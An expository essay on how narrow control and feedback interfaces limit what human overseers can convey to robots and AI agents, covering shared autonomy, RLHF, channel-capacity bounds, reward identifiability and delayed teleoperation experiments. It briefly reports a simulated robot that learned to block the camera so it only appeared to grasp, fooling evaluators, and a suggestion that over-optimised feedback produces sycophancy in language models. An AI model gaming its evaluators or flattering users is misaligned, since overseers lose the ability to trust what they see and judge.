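# What is lost when humans oversee agents through low-bandwidth control and feedback interfaces

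## Overseeing an agent through an interface

Human oversight of robots and AI systems means directing them, judging what they do, and correcting them when they go wrong. The person is the overseer and the system is the agent. The interface between them includes everything the overseer sees of the agent and every signal the overseer can send, through devices such as a joystick, a camera, a pair of buttons, or a force sensor in a robot's wrist. Apart from what its designers built in, the agent learns what the overseer wants only through this interface.

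A small example will serve throughout. A robot arm has to carry a full cup of coffee across a desk. Its owner wants the cup upright, wants the arm to stay clear of a laptop, and wants it to move briskly but not near people. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use nearly the same scene to test a method of robot learning, with a simulated seven-joint arm, a laptop, a person, and an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker that have no bearing on the task. Written out in full, the owner's wishes are longer than they first look:

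- Goal: the cup ends up on the coaster at the far side.
- Path: around the laptop, never over it.
- Pace: brisk over open desk, slow within reach of a person.
- Force: a grip firm enough to hold a paper cup and too light to crush it.
- Priorities when these conflict: if the only way round the laptop passes close to someone's hand, wait.
- Exceptions: an empty cup may tilt.
- Reasons: coffee ruins electronics, so a phone left on the desk deserves the same wide berth as the laptop.

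Although the reasons come at the bottom, they are important because anyone who knows why the laptop is off limits can work out what to do about the phone without asking.

### What four interfaces let the owner say

Suppose the owner has a two-axis joystick. At any instant they can move the arm's hand in one direction within a plane and control its speed. Rajapakshe, Odobez and Senft (2025), in *Giving Sense to Inputs*, point out that a hand in space moves in six dimensions, three of position and three of rotation, while the joysticks that wheelchair users already know offer two. One common workaround is to switch modes. In an example from *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), the stick moves the hand horizontally in one mode and sets its height and rotation about the vertical in another. Changing what the axes control takes a few seconds with the mouth-operated joystick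 in *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026), which steers a four-legged robot with an arm. The owner can therefore convey goal, path and pace, but only piece by piece, by driving the arm through them. Priorities and exceptions show up in how the owner steers, since no stick position stands for either.

The owner watches two video clips of the arm carrying the cup in different ways and picks the better one. The choice can depend on anything visible in the clips, including pace and priorities. But it is a single answer about two whole stretches of behaviour, so it doesn't show which difference between them decided it. If both clips end with the cup on the coaster, the choice gives no information about the goal. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes this point with a similar navigation example.

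A push on the arm is more local. The owner sees the cup heading over the laptop and shoves the arm sideways. The push has a place, a moment, a direction and a strength. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) treats such a push as evidence about what the person wants in general, not only on the present path, so a robot pushed closer to one table should also move closer to a second table. The push does not show the owner's reason, which may have been to protect the laptop or the papers next to it.

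The fourth interface is a single recorded demonstration, in which the owner guides the robot's arm by hand from start to coaster. It provides the most information of the four because it specifies the whole path, the pace, and the tilt of the cup at every point. But it doesn't cover situations that did not come up. Nobody was sitting at the desk that day, so the recording contains nothing about people. It can also be ambiguous, since a wide swing near the end might reflect the owner's preference or just a stiff elbow.

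### The display channel and the command channel

An interface has a display channel, which carries information about the agent and its surroundings to the overseer, and a command channel, which carries the overseer's signals that steer or evaluate the agent. Each channel has a bandwidth, the amount of information it carries per second or per use. In *Teleoperation and Beyond for Assistive Humanoid Robots*, Goodrich, Crandall and Barakova (2013) define the remote operation of a humanoid robot partly by its channel, which is "subject to latency and bandwidth limitations" (latency is the lag between a command and the response).

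An interface can limit either the commands a person sends or the feedback they receive. An owner who stands beside a robot arm with a joystick sees nearly everything but can tell the arm very little. In other cases, the feedback is limited. In 2001, a surgeon in New York used a remote-controlled robot to remove the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016) note in *Telerobotics* that the system gave no force feedback, so the surgeon could not feel what the instruments touched and had to work by sight alone.

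A narrow display also makes feedback less reliable, because people can only judge what they see. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot trained to grasp objects using people's judgements of video clips. It learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. People could send their judgements normally and gave them honestly, but the flat picture made depth hard to see. More judgements of the same picture would presumably have reinforced the trick. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

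A camera mounted straight above the desk would cause a similar problem in the cup example, because it would show the cup's distance from the laptop clearly but barely show its tilt.

### From direct control to delegation

Interfaces also differ in how much they leave to the machine. Teleoperation is control of a machine at a distance through an input device. Goodrich and colleagues quote the engineer Thomas Sheridan's classic definition of it as "direct and continuous control". For example, a robot arm moves when its owner moves the stick and stops when the owner lets go.

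In shared autonomy the machine infers what the operator wants and combines its own actions with the operator's input. A common way to do this, which Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, set out, is a weighted average:

*u* = (1 − *α*) *h* + *α* *r*

Here *h* is the operator's command, *r* is the motion the machine computes toward its best guess at the goal, and *u* is the motion the arm makes. The weight *α* lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the machine's confidence in its guess. If the operator nudges the stick roughly toward the coaster, the machine starts to rate the coaster as a likelier goal than the bookshelf behind it, and takes over more of the steering as the evidence grows.

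The operator would like to see the robot's guess about their goal, but often can't. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user guiding a robot arm toward a tissue, with a cup in much the same direction. When the arm begins to help, its motion would look the same for either object, so the user can't tell whether it has inferred the right one. If it hasn't, the user finds out only once the arm has veered well off course. The display channel has to carry more under shared autonomy than under plain teleoperation, because the operator also needs to know what the robot has inferred.

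Supervisory control delegates more to the machine, which runs its own control loops while the overseer sets goals and intervenes at intervals. Niemeyer and colleagues trace the idea to work by Ferrell and Sheridan in 1967, and to an analogy with managing a subordinate who receives high-level directives and sends back summaries. For example, signals take minutes to reach the Mars rovers, so an operator on Earth specifies where a movement should end and the rover uses its own sensors to get there. The cup's owner would tap the coaster on a screen, watch, and keep a finger near the stop button. Approving a software agent's plan with a button is also supervisory control.

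These are regions of a spectrum, and real systems mix them. As people delegate more, they give fewer commands, but the agent needs to know more, and different preferences have to pass through the interface. A teleoperator never needs to tell the arm that the laptop matters because they can steer around it themselves. If the arm plans its own path, it needs that preference before it lifts the cup off the table.

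### Policies, trajectories and rewards

An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions it goes through. A reward function scores its behaviour numerically to represent what the overseer wants. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates these terms with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. Its policy might be to switch the heater on whenever the room is colder than that. A trajectory is the sequence of room temperatures and heater switches over an evening. The reward is 1 at each step when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

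Merker and colleagues build the reward for the cup from four numbers measured at each moment: the horizontal distance to the laptop, the horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. A trajectory's score is the weighted sum of these numbers, added up over all its moments. The weights set the priorities, so with a heavy weight on the laptop and a light one on the person, the arm will brush past someone's shoulder to keep the cup away from the laptop. A reward function can only express preferences about things its designers chose to measure. None of the four numbers measures speed, so no setting of the weights can express "briskly but not near people".

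Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error toward higher reward, but a reward function is hard to write by hand. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward function from people's judgements. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, developed the version that later work builds on, partly for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. The agent acts, at first at random. A person sees two clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, calls them equal, or says they cannot be compared. A neural network then fits a reward function to these answers, assuming that the odds of preferring a clip depend on the gap between the two clips' total scores. A gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one means about a 73 percent chance of preferring the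 higher-scoring clip, and a gap of two means about 88 percent. The policy trains on the fitted reward, its behaviour changes, and the person compares new clips. OpenAI reports that a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such answers, which took less than an hour of the evaluator's time. A language model first learns from examples to follow instructions, and people then compare written answers to the same prompt instead of clips. Lambert describes RLHF today as one part of post-training, the work done on a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked automatically.

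An agent can also learn a reward function from demonstrations, pushes and stop signals, in the same way as from comparisons. Jeon and colleagues treat each of them as a choice from a set of options, and the agent assumes that people are more likely to pick options with higher reward. For a comparison, the choice set is the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, it is every trajectory the person could have shown; for a push, every push they could have given; and for the off switch, stopping the robot or leaving it alone. The agent knows the set for certain only in the comparison. In the other cases its designers have to assume one, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can lead to worse inferences about the reward. For example, an owner in a desk chair may push the arm only as far as they can reach. If the designers assumed the owner could push it any distance, the agent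 will infer that the owner wanted the arm exactly where the push ended.

### Where intent gets lost

Sometimes the overseer has no clear intent to communicate. The owner may not have considered whether the arm should wait or take a detour when a colleague leans across the desk. Merker and colleagues start from a milder case, in which someone teaching a robot to carry a mug may pay little attention to how close it gets to a person, because people have limited working memory. Their method assumes that the preference exists and that a better-aimed question will bring it out. That assumption seems right for distance to a person, but less obviously right for the colleague leaning across the desk. In the setup of Christiano and colleagues, an evaluator who has no view can report that two clips are incomparable, but that pair is then left out of the training data.

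Other intent is clear to the person but cannot be expressed through the interface. The owner knows that it is fine for an empty cup to tilt, but the joystick has no way to convey that exception. More feedback of the same kind can make up for too little information, but not for information of the wrong kind. A path that one push cannot describe may be conveyed in ten. But if both clips in every comparison end on the coaster, the thousandth comparison provides as little information about the goal as the first.

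A signal can also arrive intact but be misread. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries past obstacles. A person pushes one arm away from an obstacle, which also brings it closer to the other arm. A robot that treats each correction as an isolated event will learn that the person wants the bag squeezed. The person wanted to avoid squeezing it, and would have shown this with the next push.

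These failures can look identical from the outside. When the arm carries hot coffee too close to someone's elbow, the arm's owner may never have thought about elbows, may have had no way to mention them, or may have given a push that the arm misinterpreted as correcting something else. Which parts of an overseer's intent get through a narrow interface, and which are lost or distorted? And how far does the interface's design limit the values that a system can learn from its user?

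## How much a feedback channel can carry

Information theory measures a signal by how much uncertainty it removes. This gives an upper limit on how much an agent can learn from a given number of answers, pushes or demonstrations. But the measure does not depend on what the signal is about, so an interface can carry a lot of information about the path of a coffee cup and very little about why its owner chose that path.

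### Bits, noise and capacity

Information is measured in bits. *Interactive Inference* (2025) gives Claude Shannon's definition, in which a message that had probability *P* of arriving carries −log₂ *P* bits. An answer with a one-in-two chance carries 1 bit, an answer with a one-in-eight chance carries 3, and an answer that was certain beforehand carries none. The average over all possible messages is the entropy, *H*, which measures how uncertain the receiver is before the message arrives. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) illustrates this with the game Twenty Questions. A well-designed yes-or-no question reveals 1 bit, so twenty of them can single out one item among 2²⁰, or about a million.

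Suppose a robot's designers have listed 1,024 ways in which the owner of the coffee cup might want it carried, all equally likely. The robot's uncertainty is 10 bits. A comparison between two clips has two possible answers and can carry at most 1 bit, so the robot needs at least ten comparisons. It needs more if it asks poor questions, such as ones whose answers it can already predict. An answer it can predict with 90 percent confidence carries only 0.47 bits on average.

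People also make mistakes. Mutual information is the uncertainty about one thing minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

Suppose the owner picks the clip they actually prefer in 75 percent of comparisons. Before the answer, the robot has 1 bit of uncertainty about which clip is better. Afterward it is 75 percent sure, which leaves 0.81 bits, so the answer carried 0.19 bits. A channel's capacity is the most mutual information it can deliver per use. Here the capacity is 0.19 bits, so reliably singling out one of 1,024 intentions takes at least 53 answers, instead of the ten needed if every answer were correct.

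Getting close to 53 answers would require an elaborate scheme of overlapping questions. A simpler method is to ask each of the ten questions 21 times and go with the majority answer. That takes 210 answers and gets all ten right about 94 percent of the time. It also relies on the mistakes being independent, but an owner who judges the cup's tilt through the overhead camera may well make the same mistake all 21 times.

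The noise also depends on the question. In the usual model of comparisons, an accuracy of 75 percent corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 between the two clips' scores. An answer carries 0.47 bits when the gap is 2 but only 0.007 bits when it is 0.2, so the robot would need about 140 answers at the smaller gap to collect one bit. The most useful questions are ones the owner can answer confidently but whose answers the robot is unsure of.

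Other signals have higher ceilings, because there are more distinct signals that the overseer could send:

| Signal | Possible signals | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two clips | 2 | 1 |
| Comparison that allows "equal" | 3 | 1.6 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Stop button, pressed at one of ten steps or never | 11 | 3.5 |
| Demonstration of ten steps, five actions per step | 9,765,625 | 23.2 |

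The demonstration appears to carry far more information than the other kinds of feedback, but much of that information is about the path rather than the values behind it. Suppose the five actions are moving the cup one square up, down, left or right and leaving it where it is, and the coaster is five squares up and five to the right. There are 252 shortest routes across an open desk, so seeing which one the owner took gives the robot about 8 bits. If the owner had no preference among those routes, the robot learns nothing from those 8 bits about what the owner wants. And if the robot is choosing among only eight possible reward functions, a demonstration of any length can give it at most 3 bits about which one is right.

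In practice these ceilings are a poor guide to which kind of feedback works best. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained agents in ten simulated environments on six kinds of feedback generated from the known reward. A rating from 1 to 10 can carry twice as much information as a comparison with ties, but the best results generally came from descriptions, which either score a group of similar situations and actions or rank two such groups. Demonstrations did best in one environment, a simulated swimmer.

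### From a choice to a reward function

To use a signal, the agent has to infer a reward function from it. Jeon and colleagues' model, reward-rational choice, treats every signal as a choice from a set of options. But a reward function scores behaviour, and many signals, such as the sentence "avoid the rug", are not behaviours. The model therefore uses a grounding function, *ψ*, to translate each option into a trajectory or a range of trajectories. "Avoid the rug" becomes all the trajectories that stay off the rug, each equally likely. Pressing the off switch becomes the trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. Comparisons need no translation because their options are already trajectories.

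The probability that a person chooses option *c* is then

*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* · *r*(*ψ*(*c*)))

where *r* is the reward function and the sign ∝ means that the probabilities of all the options in the choice set are scaled to add up to 1. The number *β* stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and as *β* grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

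The robot uses Bayes' rule to apply this in reverse. Suppose it considers two reward functions equally likely. Under one, a detour around the laptop scores one point more than the direct path, and under the other it scores one point less. The owner chooses the detour. With *β* = 1, the robot becomes 73 percent confident that the owner wants to protect the laptop, so the choice has given it 0.16 bits of information. With *β* = 3, it becomes 95 percent confident and gains 0.72 bits. The designers have to estimate *β*, and if their estimate is too high, the robot will treat a careless click as strong evidence of what the owner wants.

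Jeon and colleagues illustrate what different signals rule out with a small grid in which a robot has to cross a room with a rug. The reward has three weights, for being on the rug, for getting it dirty, and for reaching the goal:

- In the comparison, one path crosses the rug and the other goes around, and both reach the goal. Choosing the second rules out every reward function that favours being on the rug. It leaves the weight on the goal open.
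- A demonstration of the path around the rug competes with every other path the person could have shown. Some of those never reach the goal, so it also rules out rewards that make the goal bad. Others graze the rug, so it rules out rewards that favour dirt.
- A correction works much like the demonstration, except that all the corrected paths still end at the goal. It therefore gives no information about the goal.

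The possibilities a signal rules out depend on the alternatives in its choice set. If the designers had restricted the choice set to paths that reach the goal, the same demonstration would have given no information about the goal, because every alternative would also have reached it.

Jeon and colleagues also had the robot request whichever type of feedback had the highest expected mutual information between the answer and the reward. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were best early on, when the robot had little information, and comparisons were best later for fine-tuning.

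In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) find a similar reversal when they measure how many reward functions remain consistent with the feedback. With five items of each feedback type in a small grid, demonstrations leave the fewest, because each one compares a path with many alternatives, and emergency stops leave the most. With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave the fewest, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration only shows that the best path beats others from the same starting point. These results assume a teacher who never makes a mistake and an interface that can show any pair of paths, which is hard to provide outside a small grid.

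Signals with the same nominal capacity can also differ in value. In another of their environments, where the agent has to avoid lava, Larian and colleagues drew the feedback at random and found that emergency stops gave more information about the reward than comparisons did. The stops clustered around moments when the agent was about to enter the lava, the most important thing to learn about. Comparisons revealed less about the lava because two randomly chosen paths rarely differed in whether they touched it.

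### A lower bound on error, and when repetition beats it

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses the same theory to argue that feedback imposes a minimum error on any system that learns from it. It describes the overseer as a two-stage chain in which the person's values, *U*, lead to an internal judgement, *H* (not entropy here), which leads to an observable signal, *Y*. The agent sees only *Y* and the context.

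Each stage can lose information, and no later stage can restore it, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. The signal therefore carries no more information about the person's values than the judgement did, and no more than the interface lets through. If the cup owner's judgement captures 5 bits of a 10-bit intention and the interface is a pair of buttons, at most 1 bit gets through the interface. A better interface could raise that to 5 bits. Exceeding 5 bits would require a better-informed judgement, for which the owner might need a second camera.

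Cao then applies Fano's inequality, a standard result that links missing information to errors. Suppose there are *M* equally likely intentions, each with its own right action, and any wrong action counts as one error. An agent that receives *C* bits about the intention must satisfy

error rate ≥ 1 − (*C* + 1) / log₂ *M*

With 1,024 intentions and a 5-bit channel, the error rate is at least 1 − 6/10, or 0.4. Lowering it to 0.1 takes at least 8 bits, or 17 if there are about a million intentions. The required capacity grows with the logarithm of the number of intentions, and Cao concludes from this that systems meant to respect many people's values need a proportionally better channel.

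The bound holds for any channel that carries 5 bits, but some of these channels produce many more errors than others. An error-free signal with 32 possible values carries 5 bits and can identify at most 32 of the 1,024 intentions, for an error rate of 97 percent. A channel that reveals the intention completely half the time and reveals nothing the other half also carries 5 bits on average, but its error rate is about 50 percent, not far above the minimum.

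Cao concludes that more samples alone cannot lower the error, because the number of training examples does not appear in the formula. This conclusion holds only under particular conditions. In the theorem, the agent receives a single signal about the intention and then acts. For whole datasets, Cao assumes that each example has a new target, drawn independently of the others. The total information in the dataset then grows as the number of examples times the capacity, but it is information about many different targets.

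The conclusion fails if the overseer has one stable intention and the agent can ask about it repeatedly. With the channel that works half the time, two independent attempts both fail a quarter of the time, so the error rate is about 0.25, below the supposed minimum of 0.4. A third attempt lowers it to about 0.125. Repetition also lowers the Fano bound for the 75-percent comparisons, from 0.71 with ten comparisons to 0.33 with thirty and zero with 48.

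Cao's conclusion holds in two situations. The first is when the target is new every time. If each user of a chatbot wants something different and gives one ambiguous instruction, the system can't learn what this user meant from a million labels by other users, except by learning what people usually mean. The second is when the repeated answers all come from a single judgement. Suppose the owner watched the cup once, through the overhead camera, and formed an impression that contains 5 bits about their real preference. If they answer a thousand questions from that impression, the answers together still carry at most 5 bits about the preference, and the error rate stays at 0.4 or above. More questions help only if the owner looks at the cup again or reconsiders their judgement.

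Cao also suggests that once training has extracted the useful information, further optimisation fits the channel's quirks, and that this may explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear. This is an interpretation of the mathematics, because the bound limits how much the agent can learn but doesn't determine which errors it will make.

### The rate that control requires

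An agent can learn a stable preference slowly, but delay matters more in control because the world keeps changing while the overseer responds.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described a basic version of this limit in the 1950s and called it the law of requisite variety. Suppose eight different things can go wrong with the robot arm and each needs its own response. An overseer with only two buttons can reduce the eight possible outcomes to four at best. In bits, the disturbances have 3 bits of variety and the responses have 1, so at least 2 bits of variety remain in the outcome. The law assumes that different disturbances produce different outcomes when met with the same response. To get the same outcome every time, the overseer needs a separate response for each disturbance that requires its own.

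Control theorists later proved a dynamic counterpart, the data-rate theorem. It concerns linear systems, in which every deviation from the target is multiplied by a fixed factor at each time step. These factors are the system's eigenvalues, written *λ*. A factor with a magnitude above 1 makes the deviation grow, so that part of the system is unstable. A controller can keep the system stable only if the channel in the control loop carries more than

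the sum of log₂ |*λ*| over the unstable eigenvalues, in bits per step.

Suppose a controller knows the position of a drifting object to within a centimetre, and this uncertainty doubles at each step. After one step it is two centimetres, and a single bit identifying which half of that range the object is in brings it back to one. Exactly 1 bit per step therefore only keeps the uncertainty from growing, and the controller needs slightly more to reduce it. If a second, independent deviation grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, the requirement rises to about 1.6 bits per step.

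Balancing a weight on top of a light pole one metre long is a physical example. A small lean doubles roughly every 0.22 seconds, so the feedback loop has to carry more than about 4.5 bits per second. With a pole a quarter as long, the lean doubles in half the time, and the loop has to carry more than about 9 bits per second. These figures assume that every bit arrives intact and on time. If some bits can be wrong, the same average capacity may not be enough, because the pole falls further before the controller discovers an error.

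In this setting, the bit that located the object a second ago is little help in locating it now, so the system keeps producing new targets, much as Cao's dataset does. An overseer therefore can't make up for a slow channel by waiting longer.

The theorem also shows that delegation reduces the information the overseer's interface must carry. If a balancing robot runs its own fast control loop with its own sensors, the bits that keep it upright never pass through the interface, so the person only has to say where it should go. Supervisory control therefore lets an operator direct a robot that they could not keep upright by hand through the same link.

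### How fast people can respond

The overseer's own speed also limits the channel. Zheng and Meister review nearly a century of measurements and conclude that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. In their typing example, an advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives about 10 bits per second. They don't count how hard the typist strikes each key, because it doesn't change the text.

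The rates are similar across quite different activities. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10 bits per second. Tommy Cherry, who solved a Rubik's cube blindfolded in 12.78 seconds, took in its starting arrangement at about 11.8. A record holder at memorising binary digits managed 4.9. By comparison, the senses take in about a billion bits per second, so nearly everything that reaches them has no effect on what the person does.

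Neuroscientists disagree about what the estimate covers. Britton Sauerbrei, who studies movement at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But Sauerbrei called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. The estimate therefore applies to someone choosing between two clips, which is slow, deliberate work, but an operator who feels a robot's balance through a well-made handle may be able to use fast reflexes that it excludes.

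The estimate also depends on what one counts as signal. Zheng and Meister's table gives 39 bits per second for speech and 28 to 45 for reading, well above their headline figure, but only about 13 for listening to English. The rate for speech is about 39 bits per second when measured in speech sounds and about 13 when measured in words, according to figures collected in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025). At the low end, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at 3 to 4 bits per second. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) treats estimates of this sort as accurate to about a factor of ten, which seems sensible.

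Zheng and Meister predict that even a direct link between brain and computer would carry only about 10 bits per second of communication, because the limit is the speed of thought rather than of the fingers. One implant they cite decodes imagined handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, largely agrees but cautions that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans. Jiang's main argument is that recording more brain activity is different from receiving more messages. A word may be active in someone's brain without being what they want to say, and the person still has to select and confirm it. An overseer must also select and confirm an approval, so a system that detected approval before the overseer had decided would be fast but would not provide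 oversight.

Common feedback interfaces carry far less information than people can produce. The evaluator who taught a simulated robot to do a backflip gave about 900 answers in under an hour. Even at 1.6 bits per answer, that is at most about 1,400 bits, or around 0.4 bits per second if the session took the full hour. A typist working at 51 words a minute, the average speed The New York Times reports, produces about 4 bits per second. For this kind of training, the interface was a tighter limit than the person by a factor of ten or more. But typed words are useful only to an agent that can work out what they imply for its behaviour, and the robot's reward model in that experiment accepted only choices between clips.

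### What more bits cannot settle

These calculations assume that the signals bear on the question at issue. Suppose two reward functions would lead the overseer to send the same signals, with the same probabilities, in every situation the interface can present. Bayes' rule changes the odds between them according to how well each one predicted the signal. Because they always predict it equally well, the odds stay the same even after the agent receives a million bits of feedback. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited feedback of the given kind would single it out, so neither of these is identifiable.

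Losing information about the reward is sometimes harmless. Adding 100 points to the score of every trajectory doesn't change the choice probabilities in the formula for reward-rational choice, because the extra points cancel out. It doesn't change the agent's behaviour either, because the same trajectory is still best. The formula also gives the same probabilities for a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly and a person with mild preferences who chooses carefully, because it depends only on the product of *β* and the reward. This ambiguity is also harmless for an agent that simply picks the best trajectory.

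Failing to distinguish two reward functions does harm when they agree during training and disagree later. "Stay away from the laptop" and "stay away from electronics" produce the same comparisons, pushes and demonstrations as long as the laptop is the only device on the desk. They differ once someone leaves a phone there. A single question beforehand about a desk with a phone on it could have settled which one the person meant. There are also theorems about what comparisons can never identify when the data consist only of rankings.

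Larian and colleagues prove a general version of the desk problem for rewards that are weighted sums of features, as in the cup example. Feedback in one environment can reveal the weights only through differences between the paths possible there. If a second environment allows paths that differ in a new way, some wrong reward function fits all possible feedback from the first environment and fails in the second. In their example, two small grids of white and grey cells have the same true reward but different layouts, and unlimited feedback in one grid rules out fewer reward functions than unlimited feedback in the other.

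Their remedy is to choose the environments as carefully as the questions. They generated 50 grids with the same reward and different layouts, and kept ten aside for testing. A teaching algorithm first picked grids that would rule out different reward functions, then picked the most informative feedback within them. Agents taught this way behaved optimally in the unseen grids, whichever of four types of feedback they learned from. Agents given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did substantially worse. Unlike an ordinary overseer, the algorithm knew the true reward and could work out which questions would reveal it. It used between four and seven grids on average, depending on the type of feedback, while the random method used between five and eight, so its better results did not come from using more grids.

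## What remote operators lose to delay and narrow controls

A delayed channel can carry as many bits per second as one without delay. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, ran one video tape through two recorders, the first recording a robot arm and the second playing the tape back 3.5 seconds later. The operator saw every frame, but each frame showed the arm before the latest commands took effect. Over a link like this, the cup's owner would see the cup still short of the coaster, keep pushing the stick, and learn seconds later that the cup had gone over the edge of the desk.

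Delay makes it hard for operators to correct a movement while making it. Narrow controls force them to break one movement into several or leave part of it out.

### Moving and waiting

In a 1963 test by Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell, a transmission delay slowed operators doing remote manipulation, but they still finished the task. Some researchers had supposed that a delay would make such work impossible, as McCandlish (1966) recalls in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*. The operators made a short move without feedback, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one. This became known as the move-and-wait strategy.

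Ferrell's later experiments used a simple device that could move in two directions and grip. His operators moved and waited so consistently that he could predict how long a task would take. Black reports that the prediction needed the delay, the time the task took without delay, and the number of moves made without feedback. These can be combined in a simple formula:

*T* = *T*₀ + *N* (*D* + *r*)

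Here *T*₀ is the time without delay, *N* is the number of waits, *D* is the round-trip delay, and *r* is a short reaction time, which makes each wait slightly longer than the delay.

McCandlish's data provide a check on the formula. Operators turned two knobs to steer a pair of fingers on a computer screen, picked up a block and lowered it into a narrow hole. One operator averaged 90.7 seconds without delay and 126.8 seconds with a 3.2-second delay. If reaction time is ignored, the extra 36.1 seconds correspond to about 11.3 waits. With the same number of waits, the formula predicts 181 seconds for an 8-second delay and 235 seconds for a 12.8-second delay. The operator took 198 and 230 seconds.

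The formula works less well for a second operator, who began making large movements at half speed. It predicts 205 seconds at the longest delay, but this operator took 260. The formula assumes that people keep working the same way as the delay grows, and a long enough delay can change how they work.

Ferrell also found that the number of waits rose linearly with the logarithm of the distance to the target divided by the allowed final error. Move-and-wait would produce this pattern if each blind move missed by a fixed fraction of its intended distance. Suppose the cup is 32 centimetres from the middle of the coaster and each move misses by a quarter of the distance. The cup is 8 centimetres off after one move, 2 after the second and half a centimetre after the third. Getting within an eighth of a centimetre takes a fourth move and another wait. Each move adds 2 bits of accuracy, so under a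 given delay each bit takes the operator a fixed number of seconds.

### Where the extra time goes

Black tested whether Ferrell's results held for an arm that could move in all six dimensions. The operator held a control arm, and the robot arm copied its movements. Three students practised for four and a half hours each and then completed 360 trials, half of them with a 3.5-second delay. They stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and lowered a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Nobody told them how to cope with the delay, but all three moved and waited.

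The tasks took roughly ten times as long with the delay, and the average time again rose linearly with the number of waits. These figures cover only successful attempts, because Black stopped any trial in which a mistake spoiled the task and had the student repeat it later.

Black separately timed how long it took to fetch, carry, and place the object in each task. Fetching took about the same share of the total time with and without delay. Carrying took a smaller share under delay and placing took a larger one. The students carried objects in a few large moves with little regard for accuracy, then placed them with many small moves, each followed by a wait.

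In the plate task, a tighter fit made no significant difference to placing time without delay, but it made a clear difference with delay. The peg task showed the opposite pattern, which Black attributes partly to the students' trouble judging depth on a television screen. The larger share of time spent on placing, which appeared in all three tasks, is better evidence that delay hurts precision most.

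Without delay, the students learned to judge depth by rocking the gripper back and forth around the target and watching how the picture changed. They couldn't do this with a 3.5-second delay, even though the picture was just as detailed, and they often lowered the peg in front of the hole or behind it.

Waiting also caused problems because the students had to hold the control arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could move it enough to spoil a careful alignment. Black had also switched off the arm's force feedback, so a student could press the gripper into the table without feeling it. The gripper then stuck, and the student sometimes went through several rounds of moving and waiting before noticing. Black recommended a brake to hold the arm during waits and some display of force, even if only a visual signal.

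Despite the delay, the students comfortably moved in several dimensions at once. Black thought it would have been difficult to train them to align the arm one dimension at a time.

### A slow robot and a late one

A robot can lag behind its operator because commands reach it late or because it moves slowly. Rakita, Mutlu and Gleicher (2020) compared the two in *Effects of Onset Latency and Robot Speed Delays on Mimicry-Control Teleoperation*. Their 21 participants stood behind a robot arm and moved a handheld controller, and the robot's hand followed in real time. The ordinary system took about 90 milliseconds to respond. In three conditions the researchers raised this to 250, 500 and 750 milliseconds. In three others they kept the ordinary response time and lowered the robot's top speed to produce roughly equivalent lags.

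Every participant attempted three tasks in all seven conditions, with a one-minute limit per task. The tasks were to put two foam blocks into a toy bin, stir five times around a ring-shaped cake pan, and trace the letters "hri" in cursive. The researchers lost 24 of the 147 sets of trials to gripper faults.

No participant finished the toy task in time when latency was 500 or 750 milliseconds, but slowing the robot caused no such failures. Tracing became significantly less accurate as latency rose and tended to become more accurate as the robot got slower. Latency also lowered participants' ratings of how predictable and trustworthy the robot was, but they generally rated even the slowest robot about as highly as the ordinary one, or higher.

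The participants' hand movements help explain the difference. With a slow robot, people moved their hands well ahead of it, but the robot always headed for the hand's current position as fast as it could, so they saw it respond immediately when they changed direction. With a delayed robot, they saw the result of a command they had given half a second or more earlier. By the time the robot reached the top of the letter "h", it was too late to tell it to turn, and people overshot the top significantly more with a 750-millisecond delay than with the ordinary system.

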